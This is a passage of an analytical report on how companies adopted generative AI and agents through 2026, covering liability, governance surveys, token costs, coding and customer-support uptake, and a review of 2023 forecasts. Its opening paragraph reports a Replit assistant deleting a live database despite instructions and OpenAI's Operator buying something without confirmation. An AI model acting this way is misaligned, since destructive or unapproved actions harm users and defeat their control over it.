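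The law is less clear when an agent acts instead of just saying something. In two incidents from 2025 listed by Rabanser and colleagues, an AI assistant made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database after it had been told not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), it is still "wide open" whether the user, the company deploying the agent or the model's developer should pay in such cases. The legal consultant Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and therefore as evidence of poor safeguards. He advises companies to document how they control the risks.

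A contract can settle part of the question of who bears the losses when an AI agent makes a mistake, though usually not in the customer's favour. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to about what the customer pays in a year. If a company pays $48,000 a year for a customer-service agent and the agent causes losses of $500,000, the company might recover less than a tenth of them. Because of that risk, it may have the agent draft replies for employees to send, so it still needs those employees and their software accounts.

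Banks have particular reason to be careful because they can end up paying for purchases made by an agent they neither chose nor instructed. If a customer lets a shopping agent use her account and it buys a sofa she didn't want, she may ask the bank for the money back. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that think they might be "liable further down the chain" are stopping the activity. AlixPartners earns money by advising companies on such changes, and Hornby says its business is growing because of AI, but the incentive he describes is plausible. A bank that allows such purchases takes on a risk it can't measure, while most of the benefit goes to the customer and the shop.

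### What companies say stops them

Cloudera, which sells software for storing and managing company data, paid Wakefield Research to survey 1,500 IT leaders in September 2026. *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* (Tredger, 2026) reports the answers of the 525 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Governance, meaning the rules and approvals that control how a company uses AI, was a barrier for 75 percent of them, while only 45 percent named the cost of tokens and of running models.

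Cloudera's Warren Olivier said governance takes so long because, for each new use, somebody has to approve where the data comes from, who sees the results and what happens when they are wrong. Companies often do this by hand, one project at a time, and may have to repeat it for every data centre or cloud service involved. Cloudera wants to sell them a way of doing it once, so the survey's emphasis suits its business. Still, the answer is what one would expect from the legal cases.

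Of the organisations surveyed worldwide, 98 percent had withdrawn an AI deployment because of invented answers, errors or unexpected behaviour. The figure is hard to interpret because it would include both a company that shut down one small chatbot and one that abandoned a hundred-million-dollar project. Olivier sees it as partly good news, since companies can withdraw a deployment only if they are monitoring it. He adds that trials usually use tidy data and a narrow task, while in real use the model has to handle years of messy records and employees who do things nobody tested.

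A smaller South African survey supports the idea that withdrawal isn't always failure. DayOne, a network of technology professionals, ran it with four partner companies and received 282 responses. Of those who answered, 44 percent said their organisation had abandoned an AI project, and organisations with more mature AI operations were more likely to have done so. Respondents also named testing and evaluation as one of the two skills their organisations most lacked. A company that can't test an agent properly has little choice but to trust it without evidence or keep checking everything it does.

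Individuals reported much the same worry. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its answers.

Fewer than half of Cloudera's respondents in the region called token costs a barrier, but 85 percent had limited or redesigned a use of AI because it consumed too many tokens. Both can be true because a company can keep an AI project going with a cheaper model or less text to process. Only 23 percent said that AI was returning more than it cost, and 57 percent said they were breaking even.

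The cost is small for an ordinary chatbot but can add up for an agent, which may reread its instructions, the relevant records and its earlier work at every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the model's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to finish a task, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step. It reads a million tokens and writes 20,000 in total, which costs $8.80. But Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million for text that the model has recently read and stored. If that covers 90 percent of the reading, the cost falls to about $1.80. That is negligible for approving a large loan, but it is several times what Salesforce charges for a simple enquiry, such as a question about a parcel.

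Failures raise the cost of each completed task. On AutomationBench in April, Opus 4.7 cost $1.80 per task but succeeded on only 9.9 percent, or about $18 per completed task. The Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each project that a client would accept could have cost as much as $950 in tokens, while the freelancers had charged $633 on average. Many projects used less than the limit, so the real figure was probably lower. Higher success rates and falling prices have since reduced the cost per accepted project. An agent that succeeds on 41 percent of projects needs fewer than half as many attempts per accepted project as one that succeeds on 15.8 percent.

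## Why programming and customer support moved faster

If slow approval, costly checking and switching costs held AI back in most departments, it should have spread faster where those obstacles were small. Programming and customer support fit this expectation. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp had classified by department, and customer support teams for 13.3 percent, according to Kharazian. All other departments, including finance, sales and human resources, made up the remaining 15 percent.

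Ramp doesn't explain how it assigns spending to departments, but its token-tracking product suggests a likely method. According to Ramp's *Set up AI Spend Management*, the product imports usage records from AI companies along with any labels they supply, such as the user, team or API key (the code that lets a program call a model). Surana writes in *AI spend moves fast. Know where your next AI dollar is going* that customers can then organise the spending by team or project. If the department figures come from such labels, a support chatbot running on the engineers' key would count as engineering. Moving it to the support team's key would raise support's share even if nobody spent more.

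Support teams' share of spending was only 0.8 percent in June. If all other spending had stayed the same, they would have had to spend about 19 times as much in October as in June. A few large companies launching chatbots or a change in labelling could have caused that. Kharazian suggests only that the teams are "possibly deploying models for customer service chatbots".

Spending also exaggerates the gap in AI use between engineers and other staff. A coding agent rereads many files as it works, while an accountant may ask a chatbot a few questions a day. Ten engineers who each use $800 of tokens a month cost as much as 400 accountants with $20 monthly subscriptions. Still, labels and token counts can hardly explain a lead as large as engineering's. In Ramp's *Ara Answers*, Kharazian had already named software engineering and customer support as the fields with the clearest returns.

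### From autocomplete to coding agents

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, began selling its Copilot coding assistant in 2022. At first it worked like autocomplete, suggesting the next line or block of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. In the trial that found programmers 55 percent faster with Copilot, 95 programmers were asked to write a simple web server. Everyday work involves more checking. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers spent 22 percent of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and only 14 percent writing new code.

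Coding agents, which became popular in the first half of 2025, do some of this checking themselves. A developer describes a bug, and the agent searches the code, edits files and compiles the program, which exposes many mistakes. It reads the error messages and tries again, then runs the project's tests and revises the code until they pass. A person usually reviews the finished change, but most of the failed attempts use tokens rather than a person's time.

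Early agents did not always help. In a trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with Cursor, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They were using it interactively, with limited models. Robbes and colleagues also cite an observational study of 19 developers, in which those who handed over a whole task did worse than those who split it up. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, and an outside agent in an accounts department has the same problem.

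Coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on, such as instruction files or signatures on commits (saved changes to the code). Robbes and colleagues counted these traces on GitHub several times. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives their estimates for October 2025, and *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives those for April 2026.

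| Date | Projects on GitHub | Share with traces of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Existing projects | 15 to 19% |
| February 2026 | 128,018 existing projects | 22 to 29% |
| April 2026 | 127,670 projects from the same sample | 26 to 33% |
| April 2026 | 12,794 projects created after August 2025 | 72 to 76% |

These figures could understate use, because developers can turn the signatures off, or overstate serious use, because one instruction file is enough for a project to count. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are unusually likely to use agents. But even among projects with agent files, AI had helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 41 percent of the new projects, compared with 21 percent of the older ones.

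A large amount of existing code does not seem to discourage developers from using agents. Among the older projects, the share with agent files was about 8 percent in the smallest tenth by lines of code and 20 percent in the largest. Age seems to matter more, since the share was 29 percent in the youngest tenth and 11 percent in the oldest. Established habits may be harder to change than established code, much as older factories had the most trouble with industrial AI. Agents may also be common in new projects because they make projects so easy to start.

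Programmers used AI heavily even before agents arrived. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). To get AI-written examples comparable to human ones, they had one language model describe a human-written function in English and another write a new function from the description. They applied the program to more than 30 million functions on GitHub.

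AI wrote 5 percent of American developers' functions in 2022 and 29 percent at the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*. heise online's *AI in software dev* gives 24 percent for France, 23 for Germany, 20 for India, 15 for Russia and 12 for China. The Russian and Chinese figures are weak evidence of how willing programmers there were to use AI, because American AI companies did not officially offer their main products in either country and many Chinese programmers use a rival to GitHub.

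In the published study, AI raised developers' output, measured in commits, by only an estimated 3.6 percent. Much of the AI-written code must have replaced code that people would have written anyway. Only experienced developers gained significantly, although newer GitHub users relied on AI more. A likely reason is that experienced programmers notice sooner when the code is wrong.

### The market for coding tools

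Companies spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, and two vendors received 70 percent of it, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). McKinsey estimated that large companies spent only $15 billion on all generative AI in 2023. According to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $2.5 billion in February 2026. By an outside tracker's estimate, this reached $15.1 billion in August, about ten times what Salesforce reported for Agentforce that month, though Agentforce had gone on sale earlier.

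VentureBeat (2026) reported that the share of Uber's engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32 to 84 percent within months, and that about 70 percent of the company's committed code came from AI. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, with engineers reporting costs of $500 to $2,000 a month each. Even at $2,000 a month, the tools would cost $120 million a year for, say, 5,000 engineers, or 3.5 percent of Uber's $3.4 billion research and development budget. Uber probably just set the AI budget before it knew how much its engineers would use the tools, although VentureBeat describes the situation as a budget crisis.

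Growth slowed in the summer. By the tracker's estimate, Claude Code's sales rose only 5.2 percent in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8 percent for OpenAI's Codex, which soon had 20 million active users. 字母榜 argues that Claude Code had already won over the people easiest to convert, because programmers have clear tasks and tests that show whether the work is done. Kharazian also found that by October, engineering's spending had fallen from its summer peak, even as usage rose.

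Customers change coding tools easily. A team that moves from Claude Code to Codex leaves its code and tests where they are and at most rewrites some instructions. VentureBeat reported that the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from under 8 percent in April 2025 to 34.4 percent a year later, passing OpenAI's share. It also reported that Uber was already testing Codex as an alternative. Ramp found that the heaviest spenders use several AI vendors at once.

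Line-by-line autocomplete has become one feature among many, so companies that sold little else have lost most of their advantage. GitHub avoided this by adding agents to Copilot. The clearest loser was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity there fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to get, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Users could leave Stack Overflow easily because they had no contracts to end or data to move.

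The systems that hold a company's code are in a stronger position, because agents put more work into them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes a collection of nearly a million pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) that agents made on GitHub in 2025. It also examines who fixes the problems that remain after a project accepts an agent's code, which is work that adoption figures leave out.

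### Customer support

Companies have mostly automated routine enquiries, such as where a parcel is, how to reset a password or whether shoes can be returned. An AI agent answers these and passes other customers to a person. Support departments were well prepared because most already recorded every enquiry, how long it took and often how satisfied the customer was.

Fin, now part of Salesforce, launched its agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved, while Salesforce initially charged $2 a conversation for Agentforce whether or not the agent solved the problem. Fin counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer or left without asking for more help, so the count could include customers who had given up.

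Automating customer support saves a smaller share of the cost than the share of conversations it handles. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 enquiries a month. Half are easy and take a worker 4 minutes each, and half are hard and take 16. At $24 an hour, the work costs $40,000. An agent that resolves all the easy ones at 99 cents each costs $4,950 and replaces $8,000 of work, so the shop saves about $3,000, or 8 percent. At $2 each, the shop would lose money. At Agentforce's later price of 30 cents for a simple enquiry, it would save $6,500.

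If the shop dismissed half its support workers because AI handled half its conversations, the rest would have time for only 50,000 of the remaining 80,000 minutes of work. Customers would wait longer, and the shop would have to hire again.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The union objected that the number of calls was rising, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support workers, but it began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but dropped its plan to do without new staff.

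Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because of its AI agents, although some of the affected staff moved to other jobs. He has an interest in presenting Agentforce, the company's agent product, as a success, but the cut was too large to be only a sales pitch.

The best study of AI in customer support examined a tool that helped workers rather than replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 workers as a company gave them, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies they could ignore. Those who had it resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but the staged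 introduction let the researchers compare workers who had it with similar workers who didn't yet. Evidence about AI agents that work alone comes mostly from companies that sell or use them.

Firms that run call centres for other companies have the most to lose, which fits the finding in *The GenAI Divide* that companies saved money mainly on outside services. Generative AI is also clearly displacing older chatbots that follow a fixed script. The help-desk software that support workers use has held up better so far, if Benioff is right that Salesforce's service seats are still growing. Kharazian doubts that support will be as profitable for AI companies as programming, because cheap, fast models are good enough for much of it.

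### How finance, HR and customer records differ

Four features could explain why AI spread at different speeds. The table entries are judgements about typical work in each field, not measurements.

| Field | Can people check the output cheaply? | Who can decide to adopt it? | How much data must move? | What does an error cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often, with automatic tests | One developer or team | Almost none | Little before release, since developers can undo changes |
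| Customer support | Partly, through complaints and repeat contacts | Head of support, with IT and legal staff | Little, if the agent can read existing records | Often a small refund, but the agent may repeat the error |
| Finance | Totals yes, judgements no | Finance chief, with IT staff and auditors | None for an assistant, years of accounts for a replacement | Lost payments or false accounts |
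| Human resources | Rarely, since a bad hire may take months to show | HR, legal and IT staff | None for an assistant, all staff records for a replacement | Wrong pay or a discrimination claim |
| Customer records (CRM) | Single entries yes, a whole migration no | Sales, support, marketing and IT staff together | None for an assistant, nearly everything for a replacement | Lost orders or leaked data |

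Programming does well on every feature and replacing a CRM does badly on every one, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most. Customer support falls between them, and it has automated later than programming and with more reversals. This order is what we would expect if the features matter, but with four features and five fields, too many explanations are possible.

Differences within a single field are more informative than differences between fields. At Bloomberg, teams accepted an AI system's changes about three times as often when the system could test them first. The company and the AI were the same, so this is good evidence that checking matters. But the harm errors do could also explain part of the difference, because a mistake that nobody catches until the program is running does more damage.

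The amount of data customers would have to move is a better explanation for why they keep their software than for why they don't use AI. Coding and support agents spread quickly without companies moving their code or customer records. Finance departments spend little on AI, even though an agent can read invoices without moving the accounts and the arithmetic is easy to check. The more likely reasons are that a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover and that auditors have to accept the process.

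Tasks within a department can differ as much as departments do in how soon AI can take them over. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment in which a recruitment firm used either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter to interview some 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job a month later. HR departments can evidently automate interviews much sooner than they can hand over hiring decisions or payroll.

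The effect of letting individual employees choose their own tools is harder to isolate. Central purchasing can give many employees AI quickly, as the NHS is doing with Microsoft's Copilot, but they may still prefer something else, as employees at Amgen did. Developers often choose a tool because they want to use it, so the freedom to choose may affect how much people use AI more than how many companies buy it.

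None of these features changed much between 2023 and 2026. Programmers could already run tests and install tools without asking the whole company in 2023, so better models must account for much of the timing. But tests also helped improve the models, because AI companies could train them on programming tasks and automatically check whether each attempt worked. Programmers may have adopted agents early because they could check the results, because easy checking had made the models better at programming, or because AI companies employ programmers and build first for people like themselves. Adoption figures can't separate these reasons. The training advantage would extend to parts of finance, such as matching invoices to payments, but much less to choosing whom to hire.

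## What the forecasts got wrong

Programmers adopted generative AI about as fast as the boldest forecasters of 2023 expected. Most other departments adopted it more slowly, and most companies kept the software they had. Enough deadlines have passed, or nearly passed, to check the forecasts one by one.

### The scorecard

In March 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that more than 80 percent of independent software vendors would have built generative AI into their products by 2026. IDC (2023), another research firm, predicted that by 2024 a third of the world's 2,000 largest companies would use new business models to "double their monetization potential" from generative AI. In a chapter for investors in its 2023 report, Bain judged that generative AI on balance favoured established vendors because they had the data and the customers, and could often add AI without the major overhaul that the cloud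 had required.

In the table, "early" means that the predicted change has begun but is much smaller than forecast. "Early or wrong" means that the forecast had no date and the change has hardly begun, so nobody can yet tell which it is.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: over 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI | 2026 | Nearly nine in ten use AI in McKinsey's survey, which leans towards large organisations | Probably right for large companies |
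| Gartner: over 80% of software vendors will have built it into their products | 2026 | Most large vendors have; small ones are harder to count | Probably right |
| Hoffman: an AI copilot for every profession | 2025 to 2028 | Most occupations have some assistant, but fewer than half of workers in most of them use it | Early |
| Garg: most established vendors will be unable to respond | None | Most have added AI, and Salesforce still grows by 8 or 9% a year | Wrong so far |
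| Bain: a dramatic fall in users could hurt vendors that charge by the seat | None | Microsoft 365 seats grew 5% in a year | Early or wrong |
| McKinsey: vendor switching up by 5 to 10 points | None | Salesforce's attrition is still about 8% | Early or wrong |
| McKinsey: $175 billion to $250 billion of spending | 2027 | $34 billion on coding tools alone | Not due yet |
| McKinsey: little in-house building for three to four years | 2027 to 2028 | About a third of organisations have built something instead of buying it | Right so far, on thin evidence |
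| IDC: a third of the largest companies double AI's "monetization potential" | 2024 | Nobody has an agreed way to measure this | Too vague |
| Bain: established vendors have the advantage | None | Most have kept their customers | Right so far |
| Lovelock: slow adoption, through upgrades to existing tools | None | True of most offices but not of programmers | Mostly right |
| RBC: almost no direct revenue from generative AI outside Microsoft | 2024 | Salesforce began selling Agentforce only in October 2024 | Roughly right |
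| Lessin: start-ups will gain little | None | Anthropic's coding agent has annualised sales of about $15 billion | Wrong |

Gartner's forecast of 80 percent looks about right if "enterprise" means a large company. Knowledge at Wharton's *How are companies using gen AI in 2025* (2025) describes a survey of more than 800 senior leaders at American companies with over 1,000 employees. About 82 percent of the leaders used generative AI every week. They were describing their own use, but a company probably meets Gartner's very low standard if one leader uses a model at work.

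McKinsey's spending forecast is harder to judge. It has spending growing from $15 billion in 2023 to $175 billion in 2027, or about 85 percent a year, which implies roughly $95 billion in 2026. Coding tools account for $34 billion of that, so all other uses would need to bring in nearly twice as much. They might, but much of that money is included in the price of ordinary software subscriptions, where nobody counts it separately.

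In *The state of AI in 2026*, the latest edition of McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents reported that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). That is more in-house building than the forecast's "relatively muted" suggests. But the survey counts a company that skipped one $5,000 tool the same as one that dropped its CRM, so the forecast about spending could still be right.

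Lovelock's forecast has held up well outside programming. Gartner also thought technology companies could do well in 2023 without an AI product if they had a strategy and a "story" for customers (Maruccia, 2023, *IT spending will increase 4.3% this year, Gartner predicts*). Salesforce had little more than that to offer in AI until late 2024, and its customers stayed.

Gartner, like IDC, made a forecast too vague to test. In the same release as its 80 percent forecast, it predicted that organisations that made AI transparent, trustworthy and secure would see a 50 percent improvement in "adoption, business goals and user acceptance" by 2026. A company could not check this even with full access to its own records.

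### Confusing ability, trials and users with sales

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Foundation Capital expected AI models to carry out entire workflows "in short order". This forecast overestimated what the models would soon be able to do and overlooked the time companies would need to adopt them. Three years later, no model scored above 10 percent on AutomationBench, whose tasks resemble the work that people do in business software. Even if the models had been ready in 2023, companies would still have had to test them, approve them and reorganise the work around them.

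Forecasters also counted trials as deployments. In its forecast about software vendors, Gartner cited a late 2023 survey of 459 technology providers, in which 83 percent had either deployed generative AI internally or were piloting it. The 83 percent would include both a company where 5,000 employees use AI every day and one where six people are trying out a chatbot. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

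Another mistake was to treat users as if they were paying customers. In *The Race to Capture Value*, the a16z article that predicted new winners in each new era, Lauten and George (2023) wrote that SaaS applications had taken about five years to get going, while ChatGPT had reached 300 million users in six months. The ChatGPT figure was probably too high, because OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users that November. More importantly, most users paid nothing. If one in twenty of 300 million users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $3.6 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of the $587 billion in revenue that Lauten and George counted for listed business software companies. Using ChatGPT for personal tasks, such as finding recipes, also does not replace business software.

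### How slowly installed software turns over

Suppose that a third of the contracts in some category of software come up for renewal each year. Customers invite rival offers for 15 percent of those, and newcomers win a third of the contests. The share of the market that moves to newcomers each year is then

1/3 × 15% × 1/3 ≈ 1.7%

or 5 percent in three years. The inputs are invented, but they show how little a correct forecast might have changed by now. Someone could have been right in 2023 that newcomers with AI would win a third of the contests they entered, and three years later the established vendors would still have 95 percent of their old business.

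AI can fairly quickly change how often customers invite rival offers at renewal and how often newcomers win. If a third of contracts came up for renewal each year, customers invited rival offers for 30 percent of them, and newcomers won half of those, 5 percent of the market would move each year. Contract lengths change more slowly, and Salesforce's have been getting longer.

McKinsey's forecast of five to ten extra points of vendor switching across the whole market looks much bolder if only a third of customers can leave in a given year. An additional 15 to 30 percent of those customers would have to switch.

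Small annual losses add up. If newcomers take 5 percent of the remaining contracts every three years, they will have 14 percent of the old market after nine years and 29 percent after twenty.

### Why the early years reveal so little

The pace is unlikely to stay constant for twenty years. New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the willing customers have them. On a graph this makes an S shape, and a common formula for it is

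share = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share of the market the product eventually reaches. r is the speed of its spread, t is the time in years, and m is when the product reaches half its ceiling.

In the early years the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). Early figures are enough to estimate r, but not K and m separately, because those two appear only in the product K × e^(−rm). The early figures are nearly the same whether the market will soon reach a low ceiling or take many years to reach a high one. Two imaginary products that both start with half a percent of the market illustrate this.

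| Year | Product A (ceiling 10%, r = 0.7) | Product B (ceiling 50%, r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| 15 | 10.0% | 49.4% |

For three years A is slightly ahead, and an investor comparing the two would probably choose it. Real figures would help even less, because a survey of a few hundred companies can easily be wrong by several points. Displacement of business software is at about this stage, so a small loss of customers by 2026 is weak evidence about 2035 for either side.

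### What happened with SaaS

The best available guide to the longer run is the move from installed software to SaaS, though Lauten and George acknowledge that it is only one case. They added up the revenue of 262 listed companies that sell software to businesses, counting those already listed in 2002 as established and those that listed later as newcomers. Total revenue rose from $99 billion in 2003 to $587 billion in 2023, and newcomers had 45 percent of the 2023 total. Their share was about half in applications ($112 billion of $231 billion) and 40 percent in the infrastructure that applications run on.

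That gain averages a little over two points a year. At the same pace, newcomers with AI would have 8 or 9 percent of the market by now, or less if their growth followed an S-curve. Garg and others who expected AI to remake every category "sooner and more radically" than people thought were therefore predicting a much faster shift than the last one.

The established companies also did well as a group, more than tripling their revenue to $323 billion, while newcomers took a little over half of the growth. Individual companies could still fare badly. PeopleSoft and Siebel lost their independence when Oracle bought them in the mid-2000s.

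The classification makes newcomers look weaker in some ways than they were. Amazon counts as established because it went public in 1997, although it only began renting out computing power in 2006. The sample also leaves out companies that stayed private. These problems affect the 45 percent figure, but they hardly change the conclusion that the shift took decades.

Established vendors have also reacted faster this time. Siebel launched its cloud CRM more than three years after Salesforce, and PeopleSoft took over a decade to follow SuccessFactors with cloud software for staff records. Within nine months of ChatGPT's launch, most large SaaS vendors had released something with generative AI. Lauten and George dismissed much of it as a chat box on top of the old product. They may have been right about the quality, but even a mediocre assistant can keep a customer from shopping around. *Generative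 AI's Act Two*, the venture firm Sequoia's review of its own earlier predictions, reports that established companies responded faster than the firm had expected. Sequoia had also thought that data would protect the best AI companies from competitors, and now thought that customers would.

### Assuming that demand is fixed

Bain warned that customers might write software instead of buying it, but writing a program means buying one fewer only if the customer wants a fixed amount of software, and it may want more when programs cost less. Suppose a company has ideas for 70 programs, 20 worth at least $100,000 each to it and 50 worth $60,000 each. If a program costs $100,000, the company pays for 20 and spends $2 million. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, all 70 are worth having, and the company spends $3.5 million.

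Foundation Capital avoided this mistake when it predicted a tenfold increase in the software market. Demand shows some signs of growing, though nothing like tenfold yet. Forrester expects the core products to survive, despite titling its report *SaaS as we know it is dead*, and projects that spending on SaaS will rise from $318 billion in 2025 to $576 billion in 2029. At that rate of about 16 percent a year, a tenfold increase would take more than 15 years. Established vendors could lose 45 percent of the 2029 market and still sell about as much as the whole market did in 2025. Forrester advises software buyers and sellers, so its projection may be wrong too.

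Cheaper code also seems to be increasing the supply of software. *SaaS platforms are surging despite the SaaSpocalypse*, published by the payments company Stripe, reports that the number of new platform businesses using Stripe rose 182 percent in a year. Stripe earns money from these businesses, which gives it reason to be optimistic about them, and the figure doesn't show how many will last.

Marketing teams have mostly added AI to the software they already had, even though AI is good at much of their work. According to chiefmartec's *Context is gravity in an expanding not dying software universe*, 85.4 percent of marketing teams used AI to improve existing functions and 42.7 percent to do something new, while 30.1 percent were replacing functions of their SaaS products. The last figure is large enough to worry vendors, but a team can replace one function of a product without cancelling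 it.

The extra spending may not go to today's vendors. *SaaS Isn’t Dead. Sameness Is* (Fowler, 2026) cites Gartner's estimate that AI agents could expose $234 billion of spending by 2030. Fowler expects companies to keep paying others to host software, secure it and maintain authoritative data, but he doubts that ten thousand companies will go on using nearly the same application, because they did so only when custom versions were expensive.

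### Forecasters with something to sell

Garg's forecast appeared in a January 2023 newsletter, for which he asked founders of companies his firm had invested in where AI was heading. Three months later, the firm's newsletter recommended a kind of AI for business data and referred readers to a paper about it by Ikigai, another company the firm had invested in. The firm disclosed these connections, and investors often back what they sincerely believe in. But founders whose companies depend on a disruption are unlikely to predict that it will take twenty years.

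Advisers have a different incentive, which is to convey urgency. In 2023 Bain was certain only that software companies that failed to start on generative AI would "be left behind". In June 2024 McKinsey warned that waiting could be costly and that first movers might capture much of the impact within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, with most of the disruption still to come. Bain is now repeating its warning, this time about AI agents, and telling SaaS companies that they have "quarters, not years", according to TechIntelPro's *Bain & Company identifies $100B agentic AI opportunity for SaaS*.

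Bain's 2023 report also described both an "existential threat" to some kinds of software and an overall advantage for established vendors. These claims are compatible, since some categories can suffer while most vendors prosper, but a reader could have found support in the report for almost any outcome.

Forecasters' financial interests alone are a poor guide to who will be wrong. Menlo Ventures invests in start-ups, yet it reported in 2023 that established vendors dominated. The lack of a date or number is a better warning sign, because such a forecast can't be proved wrong.

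### The opposite error

Some sceptics saw that few companies had changed much and concluded that the technology was weak. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take up new technology slowly, and their argument does not depend on any model being bad. Some readers came round to this view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that they might have misunderstood it.

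Slow uptake is weak evidence about a tool's quality. Suppose low uptake by 2025 was 90 percent likely if AI was weak, and 80 percent likely if AI was strong but companies were slow to adopt it. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that AI is weak at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent, up from 50. Programming offered better evidence because companies faced fewer obstacles there. By the end of 2024, AI was writing more than a quarter of American developers' Python functions on GitHub.

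During 2026 the best agents went from completing fewer than one in ten tasks on the Remote Labor Index and AutomationBench to completing at least two in five. Someone who had dismissed AI agents at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong about the agents, though right that most companies would still have the same CRM a year later. Lessin was similarly right that Microsoft and Salesforce would keep their customers, but he underestimated start-ups. Coding tools became a large business in which a start-up could sell to companies without replacing any of their existing software.

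Agents can now do much more, but that does not mean companies will give them the work in 2027. Anyone who forecasts from this year's scores alone risks repeating Foundation Capital's mistake.

### Three current positions

Selland thinks the forecasts of disruption were too early and named the wrong first target. In his view, AI companies are now competing with personal productivity software, and he cites Anthropic's tools for slides, documents and spreadsheets. He expects systems of record to lose ground later, "one workflow at a time". He argues that a vendor's economics can fail years before its customers leave, and that people often mistake a slow decline for no decline.

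His best evidence comes from small companies. ZoomInfo's *The SaaSpocalypse is real, if you're not a system of record* (2026) reports that they are dropping single-purpose tools at four times last year's rate. ZoomInfo sells business data and drew on its own records, and the rate can still be low after quadrupling. But displacement should appear first in small companies, because they have fewer people to retrain and fewer approvals to get.

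The main difficulty with Selland's view is that the software he considers most exposed is still gaining users. Microsoft's paid business seats grew by 22 million in the year to September. An employee can start using Claude for slides on her own, but she can't cancel her employer's Microsoft contract, so the choice is only partly a "one-person decision". Selland also gives no date, so another five years of steady renewals would be consistent with his view.

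Sonnenfeld and colleagues argue that investors misread the threat from the start. In their view, AI models are becoming interchangeable, while the records and transactions that AI agents depend on are becoming more valuable. They cite Booking Holdings, the travel company that owns Booking.com. Investors feared that travellers would ask a chatbot for a hotel instead. But Booking processes the payment for about three-quarters of its bookings and handles disputes and late cancellations. OpenAI also retreated from selling inside its chatbot after a poor launch. In August, Booking reported that traffic from large language models brought in well under 1 percent of its room nights.

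That figure fits their argument, but it would also fit the first years of an S-curve. They chose three companies that suited their case, and they concede that AI is disrupting older software companies and that many are vulnerable. They also conclude too quickly that Salesforce will have more pricing power because agents need its records. Agents need electricity too, but that doesn't let power companies keep most of the profit. Salesforce hasn't settled how to charge when customers use it through outside agents, and its December forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors.

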